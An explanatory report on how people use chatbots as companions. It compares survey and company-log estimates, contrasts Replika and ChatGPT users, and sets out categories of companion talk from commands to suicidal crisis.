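# How people relate to AI companions, and how this differs from using a chatbot for tasks

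## Chatbots as companions and who uses them that way

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone talks to for company, comfort or a relationship. Some companies build chatbots for this purpose, but many people find the same thing in ChatGPT or another chatbot they first used for tasks such as drafting an email. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, uses "AI companionship" as an umbrella term for building simulated relationships with chatbots, including through personal advice, emotional support and roleplay. Estimates of how many American adults have an AI companion range from a few percent to more than a third, largely because researchers define the term differently.

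### What the programs are

These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The developer then trains the model further to give useful answers in a certain tone. Each time the user sends a message, the model processes the conversation so far and generates a reply, one word or part of a word at a time. This process is the same whether the user wants a spreadsheet formula or a conversation about a divorce.

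A general-purpose assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a chatbot sold for many tasks. A companion app is a chatbot built and sold for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika, one of the best known, advertises a "romantic partner or mentor" in its app store description, and its rival HiWaifu offers a "Virtual Wife, or Loving Boyfriend". Replika's maker reported more than 40 million users in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), but that total does not show how many people still talk to it.

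Companion apps and assistants are less distinct than their advertising suggests. They increasingly run on the same underlying software, as *A Life of Its Own* (2026) points out, and a companion differs in its relational purpose and the settings that serve it. People also get practical advice from companion apps and grow fond of assistants, so it helps to classify the use separately from the product. Companionship use means talking to any chatbot for contact, comfort or a relationship. Task-oriented use means talking to one to get a result, such as a text, an answer or a plan.

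Memory and personas make a chatbot easier to treat as a companion. A language model alone retains nothing between conversations, so developers add software that saves facts about the user and gives them to the model later. The chatbot can then ask, for example, how a job interview went. A persona is a written description of a name, character and manner, which the model reads before the conversation begins and then follows. Companion apps supply ready-made personas, while users of an assistant can write their own instructions for how it should address them.

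In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) compared 398,707 conversations from late 2024. Most signs of emotional talk appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. Voice may not be the cause, since people choose it for different occasions. In the team's 981-person trial, which assigned voice or text at random, ChatGPT's text replies showed these signs more often than its spoken ones.

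Research on AI companions often discusses self-disclosure and roleplay. Self-disclosure is telling the chatbot personal things, especially things that make the user vulnerable. Roleplay is conversation in which the user speaks as a character or helps tell a story.

### What people say in surveys

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, estimates that 27% of US adults who use the internet are "AI companion users". The estimate comes from a YouGov survey conducted in May 2026, in which a thousand of these users answered a longer questionnaire. Of the thousand, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, 53% did not, and 15% chose "it's more complicated than that". Most (59%) would rather talk to friends or family, while 27% valued both about equally and 11% would rather talk to the AI. If they could no longer discuss personal matters with a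 chatbot, 24% would miss it a lot and 36% would not miss it at all.

Companion use varied more by age than by sex. Companion users made up 36% of internet users aged 18 to 29 and 38% of those aged 30 to 49, but only 14% of those over 65. The shares were 30% for men and 24% for women. Most companion users are not customers of companion apps. Rainie and Husser (2026), in their tables of the same title, report that 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Only 1% used Character.AI most. Replika was not among the products listed, but only 2% chose "other". More than half (55%) had not customised their chatbot at all, and 19% had named it.

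The number of companion users depends on how they are defined. The Elon team included anyone who, in the past six months, had used AI for at least one of seven purposes: to amuse themselves, share experiences, get advice on personal matters, have companionship when lonely, discuss feelings, roleplay situations they might face, or chat romantically. Amusement was by far the most common, at 66%. Someone who asked ChatGPT for one funny poem in that time would qualify. Among companion users who open a chatbot only a few times a year, 76% had used one for entertainment and 4% to discuss feelings. The Elon team acknowledges that some respondents may be "fooling around" for the novelty.

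The wording of the friendship question also affects the answers. When Rainie and Husser offered the same thousand people three descriptions of their relationship with AI, 45% chose "just a tool", 38% chose mostly a tool with some friendly conversation, and 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante. When asked directly, 31% called it a friend.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures, with 4% of US adults using chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. The figures come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, and *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives the exact wording of the questions. Pew first asked whether people ever use a chatbot, and 49% said they did. It then asked these users whether they ever use chatbots "for companionship" (8% said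 yes) and "for emotional support or advice" (20%). The 4% and 10% are shares of all adults, including those who don't use chatbots. Pew asked separately about "fun or entertainment", and 25% of all adults use chatbots for that purpose.

The Elon and Pew surveys disagree less than their headlines suggest. Multiplying each Elon percentage by 27% gives a rough share of all adult internet users to compare with Pew's share of all adults.

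| Purpose | Share of Elon's companion users | The same as a share of adult internet users | Nearest item from Pew, share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement or entertainment | 66% | about 18% | 25% |
| Advice on personal matters | 38% | about 10% | 10% (emotional support or advice) |
| Discussing feelings | 32% | about 9% | 10% (same item) |
| Companionship when lonely | 20% | about 5% | 4% (companionship) |
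| Any of the seven purposes | 100% | 27% | no such total |

Compared item by item, the surveys give similar figures for company and support. Most of the gap between 27% and 4% comes from including amusement and advice in the definition. The comparison is inexact because Elon asked about the past six months and left out adults who are not online, while Pew asked what people "ever" do.

The total number of chatbot users, on which these shares are based, is also uncertain. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a separate Elon poll from May, found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, well above the 49% in Pew's survey who use a chatbot at all. Growth in the three months between the polls could explain some of the gap. But in Ipsos' *National AI Usage Survey* (2026), conducted that spring, 49% of respondents had used no AI service in the past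 week, which is closer to Pew's result.

Other polls asked different questions and got different results. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a quarter of respondents had used AI to "get advice on a personal matter", which could mean a dispute with a landlord as well as a breakup. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35% of US adults have used a companion app at least once. That is hard to reconcile with the 1% who told Ipsos they had used Character.AI in the past week, or the 3% who told Pew Research Center that they use it. Some of the gap arises because Verasight counted people who had tried an app but no longer use it. Verasight also asked only whether people had "ever used AI companion apps", and some respondents probably had ChatGPT in mind.

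Surveys of young people vary just as widely. Pew found that 12% of American teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation, as Silberling (2026) reported in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*. *Playing Games with My Heart* cites a 2025 survey by Robb and Mann in which 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI "companion", but only 33% had used one for social purposes such as friendship, emotional support, practising conversation or romance. The newest figure is Gallup's, from November 2026. According to the news report that Slashdot quoted in *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), 33% of the more than 16,000 young people in Gallup's worldwide online survey said they had an AI companion and about 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, which means that many had both.

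### What the companies' logs show

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Chatbot companies can count conversations instead, and two published such counts in 2025.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) began with about 4.5 million conversations from Claude's free and paid individual accounts. An automated tool sorted them so that nobody had to read individual chats. The researchers first removed requests to create content, such as stories or fictional dialogues, reasoning that someone who wants a story written is using Claude as a tool. From the rest, they kept conversations that the tool classed as "affective", meaning personal exchanges motivated by emotional or psychological need: interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, and romantic or sexual roleplay. Roleplays counted only if the user sent at least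 four messages. This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the total, most of which concerned advice and coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

These figures are probably too low for chatbots in general, because Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, the analysis covered only text, and people who want a companion may well use other products. Any classifier will also have trouble sorting conversations by purpose, because the purpose can change partway through. Anthropic noticed that long coaching or counselling conversations sometimes turned into companionship.

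Phang and colleagues studied ChatGPT conversations by writing 25 classifiers, each a prompt telling a language model to look for one emotional cue. Five broad classifiers checked whole conversations for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. If one of these flagged a conversation, narrower classifiers linked to it checked for specific behavior, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user "honey". The team ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, again without human readers.

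Their most important result is that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional talk. The team followed people who, on at least one day, had been among the thousand heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, and examined about 6,000 of them who spoke mostly English. For most cues, even most of these users almost never triggered the classifier, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The tenth of users who triggered the classifiers most did so regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. The finding is about heavy voice users at the end of 2024, and the exact proportions may not hold for people who type. Users who had told the researchers that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers were detecting something real.

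Neither company appears to have repeated its count since. The nearest newer figure for Claude comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which found that roughly 6% of conversations from March and April 2026 sought personal guidance. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 2.9%, because it includes anyone asking what to do about a job offer, a diet or a debt, and only 12% of the guidance conversations concerned relationships. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026, but it sorts messages by topic and by whether the user is asking, doing or "expressing", and does not measure emotional cues. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* (2025) put "expressing" at 11% of use, but that category includes play and exploration as well as personal reflection.

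Companion use still shows signs of growth. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) classifies the turns in its participants' conversations by the role the participant gives the chatbot. The assistant and adviser roles dominate throughout, but the companion role gradually becomes more frequent over the period the data covers. A high proportion of the companion conversations are about mental health.

Small shares like these can still represent many people, partly because the totals are so large. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, reports that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages dealt with relationships or personal reflection, which is more than 47 million of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day.

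A share of conversations is also not the same as a share of people. If a thousand users have fifty conversations each and 2.9% of the conversations are affective, that makes 1,450 affective conversations. They could all come from 29 people who talk to the chatbot about nothing else, or from all thousand users, each turning to it for comfort once or twice. Anthropic did not analyse its data by user, so its 2.9% is consistent with either case. The same arithmetic explains how companionship and roleplay can make up less than 0.5% of conversations with Claude while 8% of American chatbot users tell Pew Research Center that they use chatbots for companionship. Those users are 4% of American adults, or roughly ten million people.

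## How companionship differs from task-oriented use

Studying companionship use requires a rule for separating it from task-oriented use. The simplest rule goes by product, so that talking to Replika is companionship and talking to ChatGPT is work. Other rules go by purpose, meaning what the user wants from the conversation, or by relationship, meaning whether the user treats the chatbot as someone they have a bond with. Pew let its respondents decide what counted as using a chatbot "for companionship", while Anthropic's researchers used an automated tool to decide.

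These rules classify most conversations the same way, but they give different results when people mix the two kinds of use. For example, a Replika user might ask her companion to help draft a letter to her landlord. A programmer might thank ChatGPT for fixing his code and, on some evenings, tell it how much he dreads going to work. A husband might ask ChatGPT to help him write a text apologising to his wife, and half an hour later be telling it that his marriage is failing.

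### Sorting by product

Classifying use by product is easy because it requires knowing only which app a person opened, not reading their messages. But this rule counts the letter to the landlord as companionship and the husband's account of his marriage as a task. This matters more if people often use a chatbot for something other than its advertised purpose.

*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, then interviewed 15 from each group. Participants came from social media and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All of them had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month, so the results describe heavy users. They ranked 16 roles the chatbot might play for them, with 16 as the most important. The table gives the average rank for seven of these roles.

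| Role | ChatGPT users | Replika users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Tool | 14.0 | 7.8 |
| Adviser | 12.9 | 10.6 |
| Teammate | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| Therapist | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Friend | 7.2 | 13.0 |
| Partner | 2.7 | 10.0 |

The chatbot people use is a good predictor of the main role they assign it. ChatGPT users ranked "assistant" first and "partner" last, while Replika users ranked "friend" first. The two groups' lower rankings overlapped more. "Adviser" came second for Replika users and third for ChatGPT users, and Replika users ranked "assistant" and "partner" equally.

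Companionship and task use overlapped more in the interviews. Fourteen of the 15 Replika users talked to it mainly for companionship, and 13 of the 15 ChatGPT users used it mainly for tasks. But about half of the Replika users also gave it practical work, such as help with writing or practising a language, and about a third of the ChatGPT users confided in it or used it as a counsellor. One woman kept two Replikas, a friend and a mentor, and asked the mentor for advice about her relationship with the friend. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people's ideas about what each chatbot is for may not have kept up with how they use it. A simpler explanation is that the survey's averages hide the minority who use a chatbot differently from most people.

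### How the two groups of users compare

The survey also measured personality, mental health, beliefs about AI and trust. Because the questionnaires used different scales, the last column of the table below gives each gap in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. Researchers usually call a gap of 0.2 small and a gap of 0.8 large. An asterisk marks gaps that remained statistically significant after the team corrected for the many comparisons.

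| Measure | ChatGPT users | Replika users | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love for the chatbot | 2.44 | 6.61 | 1.31* |
| Affective trust in the chatbot | 4.03 | 5.74 | 1.20* |
| Belief that the chatbot has a mind | 3.81 | 5.74 | 1.19* |
| Belief that the chatbot is sentient | 2.14 | 5.43 | 1.09* |
| Belief that the chatbot is a person | 2.30 | 3.53 | 0.62* |
| Household income | 5.60 | 4.45 | 0.60* |
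| Education | 3.65 | 2.97 | 0.51* |
| Openness to experience | 5.11 | 5.60 | 0.43* |
| Depression | 3.09 | 4.30 | 0.37* |
| Loneliness | 3.31 | 4.26 | 0.30 |
| Belief that the chatbot has a moral sense | 4.77 | 5.04 | 0.24 |
| Neuroticism | 3.55 | 3.67 | 0.08 |
| Cognitive trust in the chatbot | 4.49 | 4.56 | 0.05 |
| Extraversion | 3.37 | 3.36 | 0.01 |

Replika users and ChatGPT users differed most in how they saw and felt about the chatbot, and much less in personality and mental health. Replika users had far more affective trust than ChatGPT users, but almost exactly the same cognitive trust. Affective trust is trust in a relationship, measured partly by whether participants would admit their worst mistakes to the chatbot. Cognitive trust is trust in the chatbot's performance, such as taking its advice about school or work.

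The two groups also differed in their beliefs about AI in general. Among Replika users, 27.7% thought that some AI was already sentient (able to have good and bad experiences), compared with 8.9% of ChatGPT users. Fewer Replika users thought AI would never be sentient (16.8%, compared with 32.7% of ChatGPT users). Replika users were also more willing to believe that a machine could have a spirit, and they trusted AI more overall. ChatGPT users scored higher on knowledge of AI and caution towards it. The groups did not differ clearly in how much of a threat they thought AI posed.

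Manoli and colleagues take the similarities in personality and mental health as evidence against the idea that companions and assistants attract distinct types of user. The results for extraversion and neuroticism support this interpretation. The loneliness result is less certain, because the difference between the groups was significant before the correction and narrowly missed significance afterwards. A study with about a hundred people in each group would miss a real difference of that size close to half the time, even without the correction. The Replika users were also more than seven years older on average, though the team ran further analyses to account for age and other demographic differences.

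A more basic problem is that the survey compared two products whose users mostly wanted different things. Replika gives its companion a face and lets the user choose the type of relationship, and people who want a partner are more likely to install it. The survey alone cannot show whether Replika users love their chatbot because of its design or because they already wanted a partner.

### Sorting by purpose

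If we classify use by purpose, the letter to the landlord is clearly task-oriented, whichever app the user types into, because she wants a letter. The programmer's debugging is task-oriented too, even though he says thank you. Most of the people Manoli and colleagues interviewed, in both groups, said "please" and "thank you" during tasks, which fits a long line of research showing that people carry their social habits over to computers. Politeness is therefore weak evidence of companionship. The programmer's evening messages about dreading work are different, because he gets nothing from them except the chance to tell someone.

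One way to apply the rule is to ask whether the user would still want the conversation if it left them with nothing to use afterwards. The programmer would still want it on those evenings, but not while debugging. The rule has to apply to stretches of conversation because the same person can seek both companionship and help with a task in one day, and the husband with the apology does so in half an hour.

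Advice is the hardest kind of conversation to classify by purpose. A request for advice is task-oriented by definition because it seeks a result, but someone who asks whether their marriage is over probably also wants comfort. The high rank of "adviser" in both groups suggests that many conversations are ambiguous in this way. How researchers classify them can change the results severalfold. For example, the share of conversations that Anthropic classified as "affective" would have been less than a fifth as large without advice, coaching and counselling.

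### How one use turns into the other

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that people usually come to get emotional support from AI through conversations like the husband's. The paper bases this argument on earlier research, some of it by members of the same team, and contains no new data on how such use begins. It compares the process to a friendship at work, in which two people first collaborate, then one mentions something personal and the other responds warmly.

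With a chatbot, the process starts when a task requires personal background. Someone who wants help with an apology has to explain what happened, and may reveal guilt. Someone drafting a tense email may complain about the colleague who will receive it. The chatbot then responds to the feeling as well as the request, perhaps by reassuring the user or suggesting another way to see the situation. If this helps, the user may say more, and may later return with a problem but no task. Shi and colleagues add that a chatbot is available late at night or straight after an argument, when friends may not be, and that users risk less embarrassment by confiding in it.

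Individual cases fit this account. One man told Manoli and colleagues that he began asking ChatGPT general medical questions after doctors diagnosed his son with a chronic condition, and later also turned to it for emotional support. The change can go the other way, as it did for the Replika users who started giving their companion writing tasks. Some people also come to use a chatbot for more things without becoming attached to it. One woman who started using ChatGPT for her studies came to rely on it for everything and felt "lazy", a worry about her own thinking that has little to do with companionship.

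Shi and colleagues go further and say that emotional support from AI "typically" begins by accident. They cite a survey in which around 25% of US users had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports that put such support at about 3% of interactions. These figures measure how common the support is, but not how it began. They don't distinguish someone who opens ChatGPT to talk about a breakup from someone who asks for help with an email and drifts into the subject.

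The only evidence they cite about how these relationships begin is *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025), a study of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum where more than 27,000 members discuss their relationships with AI partners. The study used a language model to label the forum's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 on features including how the relationship began. It concluded that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally".

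The evidence for that conclusion is much less decisive. Only 16.7% of the posts, or about 250, said how the relationship began. In 10.2% of all posts it began unintentionally, and in 6.5% the person had been looking for a companion or emotional help. Unintentional beginnings therefore made up about 61% of the posts that gave an origin, but some of these started with entertainment or curiosity. Relationships that grew out of productive work, the route that matters for the argument, appeared in 6.6% of all posts, or about 99, compared with about 98 that described a deliberate start.

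A difference of one post is too small to be meaningful, especially because the labels are uncertain. Pataranutaporn and colleagues had a second language model repeat the labelling, and the two models agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of about 0.5 on questions that allowed a single answer.

The posts may also overstate how often people fall into these relationships by chance. Pataranutaporn and colleagues noticed that new members tend to introduce their partners in similar ways, stressing that they never went looking for one and that the bond grew out of a creative project or idle curiosity. Many add that they are not lonely. These stories may be true, but they also help the teller avoid being dismissed as lonely. The forum also mostly leaves out people who deliberately installed a companion app. ChatGPT or OpenAI came up as the companion platform in 36.7% of posts and Replika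 in only 1.6%, perhaps because Replika users have their own forum.

The forum could also lead to an undercount. Someone who has confided in ChatGPT a few times while writing emails has no reason to post in a community about AI boyfriends, and Shi and colleagues mostly describe this milder kind of support. In the 981-person ChatGPT trial, their main source of experimental evidence, people assigned to non-personal topics barely changed their preference between humans and AI for personal conversations. This is weak evidence, though, because five minutes a day on a set topic left little room to drift into personal use.

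Among people who write about having a ChatGPT partner, the relationship often began by accident. It is not yet known whether emotional support from chatbots typically begins this way. To find out, researchers would need to follow new users from their first conversation and record whether their first personal message came in the middle of a task.

### Sorting by relationship

A user can also have a relationship with a chatbot that lasts through many conversations, whatever each one is about. Classifying use by this relationship changes how we see the letter to the landlord again. If the woman thinks of her Replika as a partner, asking it for help with the letter is an ordinary favour, much like asking a human partner. The programmer is harder to place, because he may confide in ChatGPT without feeling any bond with it. The husband does not yet have a relationship with the chatbot, because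 he has had only one painful conversation with it.

People can have a relationship with a chatbot without believing it is a person. Manoli and colleagues use the term "bounded personhood" for a pattern in which people form a strong emotional bond with a chatbot but hesitate to regard it as a real person. One 52-year-old interviewee described himself as "married" to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with it, but said he was "not ready" to believe that it had thoughts and emotions. About half of the Replika users interviewed thought their companion's human qualities were genuine, and the others were unsure or doubtful.

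Some ChatGPT users showed a milder form of the pattern. A 23-year-old doubted that ChatGPT was alive, but said deleting the app would feel like "killing it". Several people said the exchange felt real while it lasted but impossible when they stopped to think about it.

Some users held back because they were not ready to grant human status to a machine, others because they feared becoming dependent, and others because they saw the relationship as serving only themselves. Manoli and colleagues suggest that shame also plays a part, and that holding back is useful because it leaves the user in control and free of obligations. One woman, heartbroken after her Replika told her it wanted a week's holiday from her, erased the conversation from its memory. But some users did feel obligations, including a woman who saved her Replika's chats at least once a month because she thought she owed it that.

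The better evidence of a relationship is therefore how someone acts and feels over time, such as whether they return to the same named character or feel they owe it something. These signs describe a person's history with a chatbot, while purpose describes a particular conversation or part of one. Companionship use is best defined by purpose, separately from whether a relationship exists, because people can talk to a chatbot for comfort without having a relationship with it and can give tasks to a chatbot they love.

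### Instrumental and relationship dependency

Psychologists have tried to measure these two ways of relying on a chatbot separately. In *LLM-D12*, Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) tested 26 statements about people's use of their main chatbot on 526 users in the UK. They kept the 12 that worked best, which fell into two groups of six. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The table paraphrases the 12 statements.

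| Instrumental dependency | Relationship dependency |
|---|---|
| Feeling less confident about decisions without the chatbot | Sharing details of one's private life with it |
| Losing track of time while using it | Interacting with it like a genuine companion |
| Finding tasks more rewarding with it | Feeling less alone when one needs to talk |
| Turning to it for decisions one could make alone with some effort | Finding that it adds to one's social life |
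| Going to it first for help with decisions | Using it only as a tool (scored in reverse) |
| Feeling uneasy about deciding without it | Feeling less alone, and so less need to talk to others |

"Dependency" here does not mean addiction. Yankouskaya and colleagues say that it need not be a sign of anything wrong, although they define the instrumental kind as "overreliance", which seems to imply a problem. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) likewise distinguishes the scale from a clinical diagnosis. The instrumental items are narrower than their name suggests, because four of the six are about decisions. The husband could raise his instrumental score by asking ChatGPT whether to leave his wife, while a programmer who used it all day only to write code might score low.

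People who rely more on a chatbot for decisions also tend to rely on it more for company, but many do one much more than the other. In the UK sample, the squared correlation between the two underlying traits was 0.50, which gives a correlation of about 0.71 (1 would mean that they always moved together). *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) tested the scale on 386 people in Spain and found a squared correlation of 0.32, or a correlation of about 0.57. A second method gave 0.59 for the UK and 0.65 for Spain.

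In both countries, a statistical model with two traits fitted the answers far better than a model with one. The German adaptation, *Development and validation of the German version of the large language model*, found the same two clusters among 402 users. The separation is not perfect, though. In the UK, the instrumental items only narrowly passed (0.504 to 0.503) a test that requires the items in each group to have more in common with each other than the two traits do.

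The two kinds of dependency are also linked to different habits. People who used a chatbot more often scored higher on both, but Yankouskaya and colleagues found that frequency was more strongly linked to instrumental dependency, so it is a poor guide to companionship. Relationship dependency was more strongly linked to using voice as well as text, and to using a phone instead of a computer.

Tran and colleagues point out that a questionnaire with a single score for "problematic" chatbot use could give similar results for someone who uses a chatbot intensively to work faster and someone who uses it to cope with loneliness. For the same reason, *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*, a review of this research, recommends assessing dependency as a profile. Rahman, Ali and Yankouskaya (2026), in *Uncovering the Nexus Between Attitudes Toward LLMs and Problematic Dependency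 on Them*, sorted 526 UK users into two such profiles. One group had higher relationship dependency, found chatbots more helpful in personal matters, and had more depression and anxiety. The other used chatbots pragmatically and had very little relationship dependency. A single survey cannot show whether distress leads people to confide in a chatbot or confiding in one leads to distress.

### Which differences follow the use and which follow the product

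Love for a chatbot depends on how people use it. Love was one of the clearest differences between Replika and ChatGPT users in Manoli and colleagues' survey, but members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI describe the same feeling for ChatGPT. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that some members wore wedding rings for their ChatGPT partners, and some grieved when OpenAI changed the underlying model. OpenAI did not design ChatGPT as a romantic partner, so this kind of bond does not require a companion app's special features, though they may make it more likely.

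Instrumental and relationship dependency were also distinct in the Spanish sample, even though most people mainly used the same product (81% named ChatGPT as their main chatbot).

So far, the differences found in income and education are between users of different products. Replika users had lower incomes and less education than ChatGPT users, but that does not mean the same is true of people who use ChatGPT for companionship compared with those who use it for work. The same caution applies to openness to experience. Advertising, price, and the fact that people often first encounter ChatGPT through a job or a university could all affect who chooses each app.

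Replika users were about three times as likely as ChatGPT users to think that some AI is already sentient. This difference might come from Replika's human-like design, from years of treating a chatbot as a partner, or from beliefs people held before they installed the app. Posts on the Reddit forum can't settle which, because its moderators ban discussion of whether AI is sentient, but a survey comparing companionship users and task-oriented users of the same chatbot could.

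## Ways of speaking to a companion, from commands to crisis

In a single evening, someone might ask a chatbot for a recipe, flirt with it, tell it about a row at work and say goodnight. For convenience, this section divides such talk into seven kinds: commands, small talk, affection, self-disclosure, roleplay, distress and crisis. People don't have to move through them in this order. Many users only give commands and make small talk, while someone else's first message may be about suicide. A message can belong to two kinds at once.

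### The seven kinds of talk

A command asks for a result, as in "Scale this recipe up for six people." Any correct answer will do, whoever or whatever supplies it. Addressing the chatbot directly, like being polite to it, is weak evidence of companionship. *Bowling with ChatGPT* analysed chat histories that 300 people donated and found that 22.5% of their messages contained possible signs that they were treating ChatGPT as human. In 71.7% of those messages, the signs included words such as "you" or "your", which people also use in task requests such as "Can you fix this formula?"

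Small talk contains no particular request. A user who writes "Morning! Raining again, so no run today" mostly wants a reply for the sake of having one. These exchanges can become a daily ritual, with a greeting at breakfast and a goodnight at bedtime. Unlike affection, small talk is about things like the rain or the run rather than the chatbot.

Most messages are undramatic, even on companion apps. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) labelled 23,805 user messages from donated Replika and Character.AI chats and from a four-week study in which 110 people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Two thirds (66.6%) showed no vulnerability, a category that includes small talk, factual questions, hobbies and some roleplay.

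Affectionate messages are about the chatbot itself or the user's bond with it, such as "Goodnight, love. I missed you today." Signs of affection include pet names, compliments, kisses and talk of missing each other. Another sign is that the message is meant for that particular chatbot, whereas almost any program could reply to a remark about the rain. Affection need not be romantic. *Frictionless Love* (2026) sorted 8,207 interactions from Reddit by the companion's role, and "friend" (36%) was slightly more common than "romantic partner" (31%).

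In self-disclosure, users talk about themselves, as in "I told everyone I quit that job, but they fired me." *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) divides disclosure into four depths: public facts, personal preferences, matters of personal meaning and emotional vulnerability. A designer might mention that she is working on a new device, then that she loves handling prototypes, then that she is unsure whether she wants to be creative director, and finally that she feels like a fraud whenever she sends off her work. All four remarks are about her job, so the topic alone does not show how deep a disclosure is.

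Roleplay is easy to recognise when the user writes stage directions, as in "*draws sword* You won't take the north gate, Captain." Invented names, narration and a fictional setting are other signs. It is hardest to tell whether the user is speaking as themselves or in character. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) notes that some Character.AI users talk to characters as themselves and others adopt a persona, so "I'm frightened" may describe a knight at the gate or the person typing. Users can also talk about their real lives to a fictional character, such as telling a cartoon wizard about their divorce.

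Distress is pain that the user feels now, as in "I can't stop crying and I don't know why." It differs from self-disclosure, which can be calm and about the distant past, and it may reveal almost no facts. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, 18.9% of user messages expressed distress with an outside cause, such as a death or an unfair boss, and 5.4% expressed distress that seemed to come from within, such as anxiety or guilt. Another 7.0% sought help with a personal problem. These shares may not be typical, because more than half of the messages and replies came from 47 Replika conversations, a few of them extremely long.

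A crisis begins when the user may soon be in danger, as in "I don't think I can keep myself safe tonight." Clinicians use Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2026) to assess how serious the danger is. They first ask whether the person has wished to be dead or to go to sleep and not wake up, then whether the person has had thoughts of suicide. If so, they ask about method and intention. Distress becomes more urgent as the answers move from a wish towards an intention to act. A user rarely answers all these questions in a single message.

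Even trained readers sometimes disagree about the boundaries between categories. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 exchanges using only five categories for users and seven for chatbots. Their agreement was 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and finer categories had lowered agreement during development. The scheme also groups suicidal thoughts with other internal distress instead of giving crisis its own category, so the 5.4% cannot show how many people were in danger.

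### The same wish in four messages

Suppose four people want help with sleeping. Each of them could ask a chatbot for it in a different way.

| Message | Kind of talk | What the wording adds | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Give me a ten-minute routine for falling asleep." | Command | The form and length of the answer | Why the user can't sleep |
| "Talk me to sleep, love. It only works when it's you." | Affection | A pet name, and a wish for this particular chatbot | Whether this is a pleasant habit or the user can no longer sleep without it |
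| "I haven't slept since the divorce. I lie there going over what I did to her." | Self-disclosure | A cause, and guilt | Whether the user wants advice or someone to listen, and how bad the nights get |
| "I'm so tired. I just want to fall asleep and not have to wake up." | Possible crisis | A wish not to wake up | Whether the user wants to die or to rest |

The fourth message contains fewer facts than the third. It mentions no event or other person and makes no request. Without its last few words, it would be an ordinary complaint about being tired. Those words matter because an older version of the scale, the Research Foundation for Mental Hygiene's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2008), defines a wish to fall asleep and not wake up as a wish to be dead.

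But the parent of a newborn might write the same sentence and mean only that they would love a week in bed. A clinician would find out which was meant by asking the next question on the scale, which is about thoughts of suicide.

The wording can also mislead in the other direction, because people in the same state choose different ways of speaking. The person who typed the command may have slept badly for one night, or may be the most desperate of the four and unwilling to say so.

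### Romance and storytelling on Character.AI

Roleplay is the main attraction of Character.AI, where users write and share chatbot characters. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected descriptions of 5,761,412 of these chatbots between April and August 2025. Their percentages come from two much smaller English samples: 1,468 of the most popular chatbots and 1,000 random ones. Half of the popular chatbots had each exchanged more than 28 million messages with users, while half of the random ones had each exchanged fewer than about 800.

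The researchers coded the relationships by hand and used a language model to identify characters from books, games or shows. They also read 2,078 Reddit posts by the site's users.

| What the description contains | Popular chatbots | Random chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user, or a hint of one | 63% | 51% |
| A clearly non-intimate relationship, such as a sibling | 5% | 6% |
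| A relationship that could be either | 32% | 43% |
| Unequal power, such as a boss and an assistant | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Jealous or obsessive attachment | 18% | 9% |
| A character from an existing fictional world | 39% | 57% |
| A school setting | 20% | 14% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |

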